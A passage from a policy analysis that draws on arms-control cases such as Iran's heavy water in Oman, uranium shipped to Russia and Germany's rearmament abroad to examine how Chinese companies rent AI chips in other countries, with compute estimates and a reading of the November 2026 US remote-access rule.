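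Even with this outlet, Iran held more than 130 tonnes of heavy water inside its borders twice in 2016, exceeding that amount by 0.9 tonnes in February and 0.1 tonnes in November. Both times it got back under 130 tonnes by shipping more abroad. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), inspectors sealed the 11 tonnes shipped in November before they left and verified them at their destination on 6 December.

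### Whether the Oman arrangement was a loophole

Albright and Stricker had already criticised the arrangement in May 2016, and they repeated the criticism that September in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016). They argued that the heavy water in Oman remained under Iran's control, so the commission had in effect let Iran exceed the cap. They also objected that the commission had decided this in secret. One of their reviewers asked whether Iran could use the precedent for enriched uranium.

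John Kirby, the US State Department's spokesperson, replied the same day. According to Iran Watch's *State Department Spokesperson John Kirby Addresses ISIS Report on JCPOA Exemptions* (2016), he told reporters that the commission had not loosened Iran's commitments or let Iran keep excess material "that it could use in a breakout scenario", meaning a rush to make enough material for a bomb. When reporters kept asking whether there had been exemptions, Kirby said the commission's work was confidential. After Iran exceeded the heavy water limit in November, his colleague Mark Toner said Iran was addressing the problem by shipping out the excess. Toner was unsure whether exceeding the limit was a formal violation, according to Iran Watch's *State Department Spokeperson Mark Toner Addresses Iran Exceeding Heavy Water Limit* (2016).

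Blanc and Acton (2017), then analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, made a better case for a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration and the Iran Nuclear Deal*. They argue that the excess heavy water posed very little immediate danger because Iran had disabled the Arak reactor and had no other reactor that could use it to make useful amounts of plutonium. They also point out that the other parties rejected Iran's claim that it could keep unsold heavy water at home. But they treat shipment to Oman as a solution and do not discuss who owned the heavy water there.

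Albright and Stricker seem to be right about the number, because a limit that leaves out up to 70 tonnes of Iran's heavy water doesn't measure Iran's stock. Blanc and Acton are right that the omission did little harm, but this was mainly because a separate part of the deal had disabled the reactor. Iran also couldn't use the heavy water in Oman without first shipping it back.

Oman doesn't appear to have returned any of Iran's heavy water. *Washington Should Threaten Sanctions Against Buyers of Iran's Heavy Water* (2019), a brief by Stricker for FDD, a think tank critical of the deal, cites a US official for this. The brief adds that the IAEA never placed the stock in Oman under safeguards or accounted for what remained there. So inspectors had verified at least one delivery, but nobody outside Oman and Iran could be sure what happened to the heavy water afterwards.

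The arrangement also depended on finding buyers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Purchases Iranian Heavy Water* (2016) noted that the American purchase would help keep Iran within the limit. According to Albright and Stricker, the US Department of Energy needed only six of the 32 tonnes and had cancelled a Canadian company's contract to supply them. If an exemption lasts until a sale, the governments that want the limit to hold may have to buy the surplus themselves.

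In March 2017, Iran argued again that the nuclear deal let it keep heavy water for which it had no buyer, and the United States answered that the excess "cannot remain in Iran", according to RFE/RL's *Iran Takes Stand On Nuclear Deal Provision That Clashes With U.S. View*. That June, Kayhan Life (2017) quoted an official who expected another 20 tonnes to leave the country.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and stopped tolerating the storage a year later. Its announcement, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Tightens Nuclear Restrictions on Iran*, required that any excess heavy water "no longer be available to Iran in any fashion", a much stricter test than location. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) reports that five days later Iran declared it would stop observing the limits on heavy water and enriched uranium. By November 2019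 it had 131.5 tonnes of heavy water in the country.

### German rearmament in the Netherlands and the Soviet Union

After the First World War, Germany moved weapons work abroad, whereas Iran sent out a finished material. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines or military aircraft, and several of its bans specified a location. Article 191, in the text published by the Mazal Library, prohibited building or acquiring any submarine "in Germany", even for commercial purposes.

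The drafters had foreseen part of the problem, since Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from sending military missions abroad. But the Allied control commission could inspect only inside Germany. The Netherlands had been neutral in the war and the Soviet Union took no part in the peace negotiations, so neither was a party to the treaty or had to enforce it.

In 1922 German shipyards set up a design office in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, with covert support from the German navy. It designed submarines for foreign navies, and shipyards in countries such as Finland and Spain built them with German help. The customers owned the boats, but the Germans kept the drawings and the experience of building and testing them. One of the boats built in Finland became the model for the German navy's Type II submarine. Workers in Kiel laid the keel of the first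 Type II in February 1935. Britain agreed that June that Germany could have submarines again, and the boat entered service 11 days later.

The German military ran two schools in the Soviet Union, a flying school at Lipetsk from 1925 and a tank school near Kazan from 1929. In return, the Soviet Union got training and access to German technology. Lipetsk trained roughly 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers. At Kazan, officers tested prototype tanks that German companies had built in secret and called "tractors". Both schools closed in 1933, and the Germans took their experience home.

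These programmes preserved a group of German designers and instructors who knew how to build and use the forbidden weapons, along with designs they had already tested. That probably saved Germany several years when it began to rearm openly. The schools had only several dozen aircraft and about ten German tanks, so counting weapons by owner would have added very little to Germany's total.

Foreign sites were only part of how Germany rearmed. Germany also hid work at home, and the scale of its later rearmament depended on factories, money and the Allies' unwillingness to stop it. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the cooperation with the Soviet Union in December 1926, but the Allies still withdrew their inspectors from Germany a few weeks later. A limit on all work by German companies and officers, wherever they were, would have made the foreign sites clearly illegal, but someone would still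 have had to enforce it.

A state under a chip limit could preserve something similar by training models abroad, because its engineers would bring home their experience as well as the weights.

### Nuclear sharing and the meaning of control

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 restricts who may have nuclear weapons rather than where they may be kept. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II bars the other parties from receiving either. Stationing an American bomb in Germany therefore breaks the treaty only if it amounts to a transfer.

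Recent public estimates put about 100 American nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard them, and nobody can arm them without codes that the United States controls. In a war, the US president could release some of them for allied pilots to drop from their own countries' aircraft. Those pilots train for this in peacetime.

American officials explained their interpretation to the Soviet Union before the treaty was signed. They argued that stationing weapons on an ally's territory did not transfer the weapons or control over them, and that the treaty would no longer apply once the parties had decided to go to war. The Soviet Union signed without publicly challenging this interpretation.

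Many non-aligned states have since objected that equipping another country's aircraft and training its pilots prepares for the transfer that the treaty forbids. They also point out that nothing in the treaty suspends it in wartime. The American defence seems sound for peacetime, because the host can't use the bombs, but it is weaker for a war, when the host's pilots would be carrying them.

Russia made similar objections for years and then adopted the American argument. In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and said this was no different from what the United States had long done with its allies. Russia would keep control of the weapons, but it had adapted Belarusian aircraft to carry them and would train the crews. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus announced in December 2023 that the deliveries were complete. NATO governments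 condemned the deployment but could not easily argue that hosting alone broke the NPT.

The dispute has lasted so long partly because the treaty doesn't define "control". A chip agreement that barred some states from controlling advanced compute would need to define the term, since a host government may be able to take over a data centre on its territory. The government would probably find the chips easier to use than a bomb that needs an American code.

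### West Germany's Pershing IA missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles in that range. The United States had supplied them and kept custody of their nuclear warheads.

During the negotiations, the United States insisted that a treaty between two states could not cover a third state's missiles. The Soviet Union replied that the warheads were American and that the missiles could not deliver a nuclear attack without them. Both descriptions were accurate, because Germany owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads. The United States later protected British Trident in much the same way.

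Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute on 26 August 1987 by promising that West Germany would dismantle the missiles and not replace them if the two superpowers concluded the treaty and destroyed their own. The treaty did not name the German missiles. A protocol dealt only with the American re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, after a unilateral decision had released them from a programme of cooperation. The German missiles were gone by 1991.

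The pledge worked, and it let both sides keep their legal positions. But it was much weaker than a treaty obligation. The Soviet Union had no right under the treaty to inspect the German missiles, and would have had little legal recourse if a later chancellor had changed course.

The Soviet Union turned out to have a similar arrangement. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. Moscow said that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty was signed and that they therefore belonged to its allies. The United States complained that Soviet negotiators had never mentioned them. An exclusion for allies' weapons is therefore safer if each party must first list everything it has transferred to them, because otherwise neither side knows how much the exclusion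 covers.

### Iran's enriched uranium in Russia

The JCPOA also produced the clearest case of hosting that helped a limit work. Iran had to reduce its enriched uranium to 300 kg before the deal took effect. Mull (2015), the US official in charge of implementing the deal, told the Senate that Iran had commercial contracts to ship its stockpile to Russia.

The ship left on 28 December 2015 with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium. *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* (Clark, 2015) cites an Iranian report that gives a lower figure of 8.5 tons, with around 140 tons of natural uranium received in return. *Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia* (Sanger and Kramer, 2015) describes the exchange as a fuel swap, with some of the natural uranium coming from Kazakhstan.

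According to The Iran Primer's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal*, Secretary of State John Kerry said the shipment more than tripled the time Iran would have needed to get enough material for a bomb, which had been two to three months. Iran could have made more enriched uranium from what it received only by running it through centrifuges. The deal allowed it to enrich with just 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, under constant monitoring.

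Members of Congress were less satisfied. At a U.S. House hearing in February 2016, Mull testified that Russia had custody of the uranium but had not yet decided where to put it. American officials could not inspect it there. Representative Chris Smith called this a flaw. Mull answered that inspectors had verified the loading and that the important question was whether the uranium would go back to Iran, which monitoring inside Iran would detect.

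Mull's answer is convincing for uranium, because Iran could do nothing with uranium that stayed in Russia. It would not work for chips, because Iranian engineers could use chips in Russia over a network while inspectors watched Iran's border for returning hardware.

Iran lost its outlet for enriched uranium at the same time as its outlet for heavy water, in May 2019, when the United States threatened sanctions against anyone who helped it exchange enriched uranium for natural uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Moves on JCPOA Nonproliferation Project Waivers* argues that this looked like an attempt to provoke Iran into breaching the deal. Iran could still have complied by diluting its uranium or producing less. But a government that can block exports can make it much harder to comply with a limit that depends on them.

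Iran now refuses to repeat the exchange. It had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, and inspectors have not been able to verify how much survived. Negotiators have discussed Kazakhstan as a possible custodian, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*. But in November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). If Iran relented, the terms would matter as much as the destination, because a custodian that had to return the uranium on request would be closer to Oman in 2016 than to Russia in 2015.

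### Use and quick recall

Hosting an item in another country supports a limit when the restricted state gives up both its use of the item and the ability to get it back quickly, but defeats the limit if that state keeps either one. Applying this test requires knowing which state the limit restricts. In nuclear sharing, it is the host.

| Case | State the limit restrained | Use while the item was abroad or hosted | Quick recall | Effect on the limit |
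|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water in Oman | Iran | No | Probably, if Oman agreed | Defeated the cap on the stock, with little military effect |
| Work in the Netherlands and the Soviet Union | Germany | Yes | Yes, for people and designs | Defeated it |
| American and Russian bombs in allied states | The host | Not in peacetime | Does not apply, because the bombs are already there | Intact in peacetime, disputed for war |
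| Pershing IA | The United States | Shared with West Germany | Yes, for the warheads | Left a gap until West Germany's pledge closed it |
| Enriched uranium in Russia | Iran | No | No | Served it |

The heavy water case fits least well. Iran could not use the heavy water while it was in Oman, and Oman might have refused to return it. The arrangement still undermined the cap on Iran's stockpile, because Iran still owned the surplus and had no deadline for selling it. Quick recall therefore has to include a legal right to the item as well as the physical means to bring it home.

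Remote access makes the test harder to pass for chips. Suppose a party has 1.2 million H100e under a cap of 1 million and sends 200,000 to a neighbouring country. If it stores them there in crates and keeps ownership, it has copied the Oman arrangement and could fly them home within days. If it sells them to a local company and rents them back, it no longer owns them but can still train models on them, much as the German navy learned from submarines that belonged to Finland. To match what Iran did with its uranium, it would have to sell the chips, give up access and keep no right to buy them back.

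An agreement could therefore keep counting surplus chips toward the sender's total until all three conditions are met. The sender would need a reason to accept this. Iran received natural uranium and sanctions relief, and a state that gave up 200,000 H100e would probably want at least a fair price.

The parties also have to decide who may grant exceptions. The Joint Commission was a sensible place to settle questions the JCPOA's drafters had missed, but it worked in confidence and could not publish its decisions without Iran's consent. Albright and Stricker report that Iran blocked their release. A chip agreement could require that, before an exception becomes valid, the parties publish the quantity, the host, the owner and the date by which the surplus must be sold.

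## How Chinese companies came to use chips in other countries

A company that rents chips abroad gets nearly all the use of them, unlike Iran, which got no use out of the heavy water it stored in Oman. Since the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies have rented a growing number in other countries. By 2026 they probably had access to the equivalent of about a million H100 chips this way. No other restriction on AI hardware has led to hosting on this scale.

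Unlike the parties to a treaty, China never agreed to the restriction, and host states such as Malaysia had no duty to enforce it.

### Why renting was lawful

The October 2022 rules applied to shipments. Exporters needed a licence to send the best chips to China, so Nvidia designed weaker ones that it could sell there without one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes how BIS then restricted those too. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, until April 2025.

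At first a Chinese company could also buy the restricted chips through a subsidiary in another country, such as Singapore. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then made this requirement part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could not be sure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. The guidance added that data centre operators acting in good faith did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice".

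The guidance is about exports and does not mention renting. If a Malaysian company buys chips made in Taiwan and later rents them to a customer in Beijing, who uses them remotely, the chips stay in Malaysia. US rules treated that remote access as a service, so the United States had no general rule about who could use the chips, although it had one about who could own them.

According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026), ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, but either company could have rented the same chips from a local operator without a licence. The difference between buying and renting was even greater for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*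 Nvidia could not sell any of them to Chinese customers, but there was no limit on how many those customers could rent.

BIS had some power over foreign data centres through its export licences. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that BIS could have attached conditions about tenants to these licences, but historically did not. It could only do so where a licence was required, and once it stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent didn't need one.

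The export rules had a separate gap for data centres inside the United States. A sale of chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS had few ways to restrict what the company did with them. Chinese companies could lawfully rent those chips too. Tan thinks they probably did, but that they preferred other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information at home. BIS restricted rentals abroad in November 2026, but its rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States.

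Congress has tried to close both gaps with the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access as an export so that BIS could require a licence for it. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one.

The delay was at least partly a choice. Supporters of controls argued that it made no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow the sale of its computing time. According to Tan, opponents argued that renting kept Chinese customers dependent on American technology, let the US government watch what they were doing, and left it with a threat to use later. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025 after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The period from 2022 to 2026 is therefore good evidence of what happens without a rule on users, but not of whether such a rule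 would work.

### What the companies rented

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, carried by Mint. In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers loaded the data there to train a model. They went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

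Their colleagues in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the data had left. The company flew the drives because it expected an internet transfer to take months. That suggests a connection of about 100 megabits per second, which would take 74 days to transfer 80 terabytes. A 10-gigabit line would have taken about 18 hours, so companies with a fast enough connection can train abroad without flying drives out.

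Renting the servers was lawful in itself, but the company rented them through subsidiaries outside China, and Mint reports that layers of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone had broken US rules or guidance. In May 2025, after the trip, the US government warned American companies to take steps to prevent customers from using their chips to train Chinese models.

Other companies made larger deals, and Tan describes these as perfectly legal at the time:

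- INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. If they were B200s, which ChinaTalk puts at about 2.5 H100e each, they provided roughly 5,800 H100e.
- Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100e. That comes to $80,000 per chip.

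ByteDance's rentals in Malaysia, which were also lawful, are probably larger than either, though no one has published a count of the chips. In its April article, ChinaTalk treated a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor as the biggest uncertainty in its estimate of rented compute. DayOne, a data centre company, operates the two largest sites in Johor that appear to have Chinese tenants. It gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

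Three sites in Johor have about 94% of the compute at the foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants in Epoch AI's data, according to ChinaTalk's November article. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Small rentals are harder to see, so the true distribution is probably less concentrated. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, according to Tan.

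Smuggling, by contrast, puts chips in China in breach of US law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How much compute they can reach

Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the four largest American ones would not tell ChinaTalk. Every estimate therefore relies on indirect evidence.

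ChinaTalk's April article estimates that about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, 460,000 of legal imports and 452,000 of smuggled chips are in China, and that Chinese companies access another 1,026,000 H100e remotely. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

ChinaTalk estimated the remote part with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a set range and calculates the total, producing a spread of possible totals. The inputs were the known clusters of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia; rentals in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, inferred from tender documents and press reports; and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The median was about a million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier is necessarily a guess, so the true figure could easily be outside that range.

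The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from demand instead, estimating that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other inference keep 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. If deployed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference. Adding 128,000 for training gives roughly 558,000. Assuming that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any given time brings the total acquired to 2.8 million.

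The two estimates were compared only after both were finished, but their match depends almost entirely on the 20% figure. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The 20% is also meant to allow for chips in transit or in reserve, which makes more sense for chips that China has bought than for chips it rents by the month.

A slightly better check exists for the count of chips inside China. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million.

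King tried to set upper and lower limits on the remote figure rather than estimate its most likely value. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, leaving 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American AI laboratories use and sorting through the smaller buyers reduced this to about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from press reports of rentals. If those reports are accurate, King thinks the true figure is close to the lower limit.

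The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study, includes the underlying figures.

| Estimate | Remote H100e | Total H100e | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|
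| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About 20% |

ChinaTalk's April figure and the institute's figure for 2026 give almost the same number of remote chips, but their shares differ because the institute's total is much larger. Part of the gap comes from smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the institute attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggling, or about 900,000 H100e, which is twice ChinaTalk's figure. The institute's count of chips from legal imports and Chinese factories, 2.7 million H100e, is also about twice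 ChinaTalk's. Some of that difference is probably due to timing, since ChinaTalk's counts for several Chinese manufacturers stopped in mid-2025 and it left out pending orders for H200s.

ChinaTalk has since lowered its own estimate of the share from more than a third to about a fifth, using a new model. Its estimate of remote compute rose by less than 200,000 H100e between April and November, even though the same November article counts about 700,000 H100e of new capacity at the Johor and Batam sites between January and October. The April estimate may have been too high, or may have included clusters still under construction.

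The shares also depend on the unit, H100e, which measures arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought as only 224,000 H100e, but the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth and is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Remote chips are therefore a smaller part of China's capacity to run models than the table suggests.

For someone drafting a limit, the share matters less than the roughly one million chips that nearly all these estimates include. By ChinaTalk's April figures, a cap based on territory would have counted 1.8 million H100e for China and left out another 1 million.

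### Whether rented chips train large models

ChinaTalk's April article argued that Chinese companies probably could not use their remote chips for large training runs because of latency, the time signals take to travel between China and the data centre. If that were right, foreign hosting would do much less to undermine a limit on training.

Latency between Beijing and Johor is almost certainly not an obstacle to training a model there. The chips exchange data constantly during training, and delays between them would slow the run, but they are all in the same building. The engineers in Beijing only have to send the data, start the run and check on it, and a delay of a few hundredths of a second makes no difference to them. Latency would matter if a company tried to split one run between Johor and Beijing. Brookings likewise treats inference as the work that benefits from being near its users,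 and training as much less dependent on location.

A reader commenting on the article made the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. That may well be true for some projects, but the restrictions would not stop a company from training on public text, and the engineers with the suitcases were evidently able to take 80 terabytes of data abroad.

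Tan thinks INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is reasonable for the largest models of 2026, but less so for those of two years earlier. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model with 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At 5,800 H100e and equal efficiency, INF Tech's cluster could have done that in about 20 days. ChinaTalk suspects that DeepSeek understated the total by a third, in which case INF Tech's cluster would have needed about 30 days.

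Tencent's contract in Japan is large by any standard a treaty is likely to use. In 90 days at half their rated speed, the contract's 37,500 H100e would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 140 times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run.

More direct evidence comes from Tan, who reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled these chips. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, who expects limits on remote access to have a major impact on the large training runs behind flagship models. The article also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory,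 who said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

Tencent's president told financial analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down. Laboratories that want a rule relaxed have some reason to exaggerate the damage, but companies also dislike giving their investors bad news.

By November, ChinaTalk had changed its position and estimated that rented clusters make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models. The estimate does not measure how much of this capacity Chinese companies actually use for training. ByteDance probably uses some of its chips in Johor to rank videos or answer questions for its hundreds of millions of users outside China.

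### What host states gain

Countries want data centres because they bring foreign investment, rent and electricity sales. Tan cites projections that Southeast Asia's data centre market will exceed $30 billion by 2030. The big American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, which make it easier for operators to borrow for construction. Before the November rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the big Chinese technology companies to double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029.

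Trade statistics show that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Some local investors also helped fund AI servers. Mint describes a director of a Malaysian family office who put $5 million into a fund that buys the servers and leases them out. The fund had found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before it bought the servers, and its managers urged the director to invest before the rules tightened.

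Much of the money invested in an AI data centre leaves the host country again, because the chips are the most expensive part and have to be imported. The country keeps the construction work, the rent and the power sales. Data centres also use a lot of electricity and water and create few permanent jobs, which has made them unpopular in parts of the United States.

### What they risk

A decision in Washington can deprive a host country's data centre industry of customers or chips. The Diffusion Rule would have limited Malaysia, and every other middle-tier country, to chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. According to Rhodium Group, that is about 50,000 H100s, and the cap would have doubled for a country that aligned its rules with American ones. The new capacity at the Johor and Batam sites in the first ten months of 2026 was 14 times the basic cap. American cloud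 companies could have added more under their separate ratios, but independent local operators would have had to share the 50,000. SemiAnalysis concluded in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the rule put many of these operators' businesses at risk.

The United States never enforced the caps, but operators still risk losing their Chinese customers. In early November 2026, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle called off a deal that would reportedly have rented Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. An operator like DayOne, which gets more than two-thirds of its revenue from one customer, would have trouble surviving a similar decision, and a long contract would do little to protect it if serving that customer became illegal.

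Hosts are also suspected of helping smugglers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, but this one is very large. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that on 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company under criminal investigation. Honest operators in the region may now find it harder to buy chips or borrow money.

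A data centre can become a military target, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites showed. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the hardware's physical safety.

### Why hosts object to outside control

Tan expects host governments to object to rules that would make their data centres identify customers and restrict what those customers do. The operators would pay for the checks and lose some customers, and the United States would gain more authority over data centres in other countries. Singapore's government has taken a middle position, saying that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls but won't condone companies using their association with Singapore to avoid them.

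Outside control may also favour the controlling state's own companies. SemiAnalysis thought the Diffusion Rule was designed to give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign competitors. A Malaysian operator could reasonably have asked why an American company should be allowed to build in Johor after the operator's own allowance had run out.

Hosts could threaten to buy Chinese chips instead. The threat is weak for now, because China is short of advanced chips and has few to export, but it may become more credible. The bank UBS, cited by Hindustan Times, expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. They would presumably look for foreign customers after that.

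An agreement that Malaysia had helped to write would address the complaint about American authority, but Malaysia would still lose the rent from its Chinese tenants. It would also worry about competing countries that did not join. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks intermediaries may be able to lease capacity for Chinese companies in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. If Malaysia turned its Chinese tenants away and Kazakhstan accepted them, they could move there, and Malaysia would have given up the income without reducing the compute available to China.

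## How the US rule of November 2026 treats remote access

On 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted the kind of renting that Chinese companies had been doing in Johor and Batam. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Under its main provision, a user rule, whether a foreign data centre can get advanced American-designed chips without a licence depends on who will use them over the network.

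### When a data centre needs a licence

The new section 744.24 of the US export regulations requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the data centre gives or will give such access, so a sender can't avoid the licence requirement by declining to ask. BIS decides applications case by case.

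The threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the chips that restricted companies can use. According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or four GB300 racks to exceed it. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 758 of them need about 1.1 megawatts. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new rule applies to much smaller installations.

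### What a cluster below the threshold can do

Dividing the threshold by 16 gives a speed of 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) 16-bit operations a second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in training. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

days to finish a run = operations needed ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ × 86,400)

A company with 757 H100s, one below the threshold, would need about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the MIRI draft bans a training run. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could do twice as many operations a second, so the company would need about 19 days. It could also repeat the training that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in about five months, if it worked as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

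The American threshold is about 47 times the 16 H100e at which the MIRI draft requires a cluster to be in a declared facility, so it is far too high for the draft's purpose. It is strict enough for the American purpose at any one site, because a cluster at the threshold would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale that matters for frontier models.

### Per customer or per site

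Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building in Osaka. Together they have access to about 14.3 million TPP, but none comes near the 12 million threshold alone. The next shipment of chips to that building needs a licence if the threshold applies per site, but not if it applies per customer.

The wording favours the first reading. Section 744.24 applies the threshold to a data centre that "is providing or will provide access" to more than 12,000,000 TPP, and it refers to the recipients as companies, in the plural. WilmerHale also counts the access that all restricted companies receive at a site. The other reading has some support, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", and a second National Law Review article has "a company". But the introduction doesn't replace the rule's operative wording, and a singular noun is weak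 evidence that each tenant has a separate allowance. An operator should therefore add up the access it provides to all its Chinese tenants. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recommends that companies address the threshold and its aggregation in their comments to BIS, so the final version may be clearer.

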